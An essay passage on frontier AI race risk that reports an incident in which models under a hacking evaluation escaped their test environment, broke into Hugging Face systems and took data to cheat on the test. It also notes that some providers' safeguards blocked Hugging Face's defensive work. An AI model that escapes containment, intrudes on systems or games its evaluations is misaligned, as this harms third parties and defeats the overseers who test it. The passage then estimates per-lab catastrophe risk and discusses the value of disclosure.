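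A rival's equally good model does nothing to prevent an accident inside a lab. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. According to OpenAI's preliminary account, summarised in CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, the models used a previously unknown software flaw to get out of their isolated test environment and onto the internet. They then broke into systems at Hugging Face and obtained information that helped them cheat on the test.

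Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion with the help of GLM-5.2. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) reports that the company had first tried leading American models, but their safeguards blocked the work because the providers could not tell an attack from a response to one. The weaker safeguards on a follower's model therefore helped to contain a leading lab's accident.

The break-in would still have happened even if rivals had matched GPT-5.6 Sol the following month. Rivals that catch up can also cause accidents of their own. Suppose each lab has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, independently of the others. Adding a third lab raises the chance of at least one catastrophe that year by 1.9 percentage points, and adding a thirteenth raises it by 1.6. One lab's effect on its rivals' chances of winning the race shrinks much faster as the number of labs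 grows. In the earlier example, it fell from 17 percentage points with three labs to less than one with thirteen.

A lab's own accident risk therefore counts almost in full, however many rivals are close behind, unless it keeps out a lab that would have been just as dangerous. Disclosure can prevent some later accidents. Karnofsky lists telling the world what happens inside a lab as one of the main benefits of being at the frontier, and OpenAI warned other developers in its report that a model could escape from this kind of test. Rivals six to eight months behind have that long to improve their test environments before they run equally capable models.
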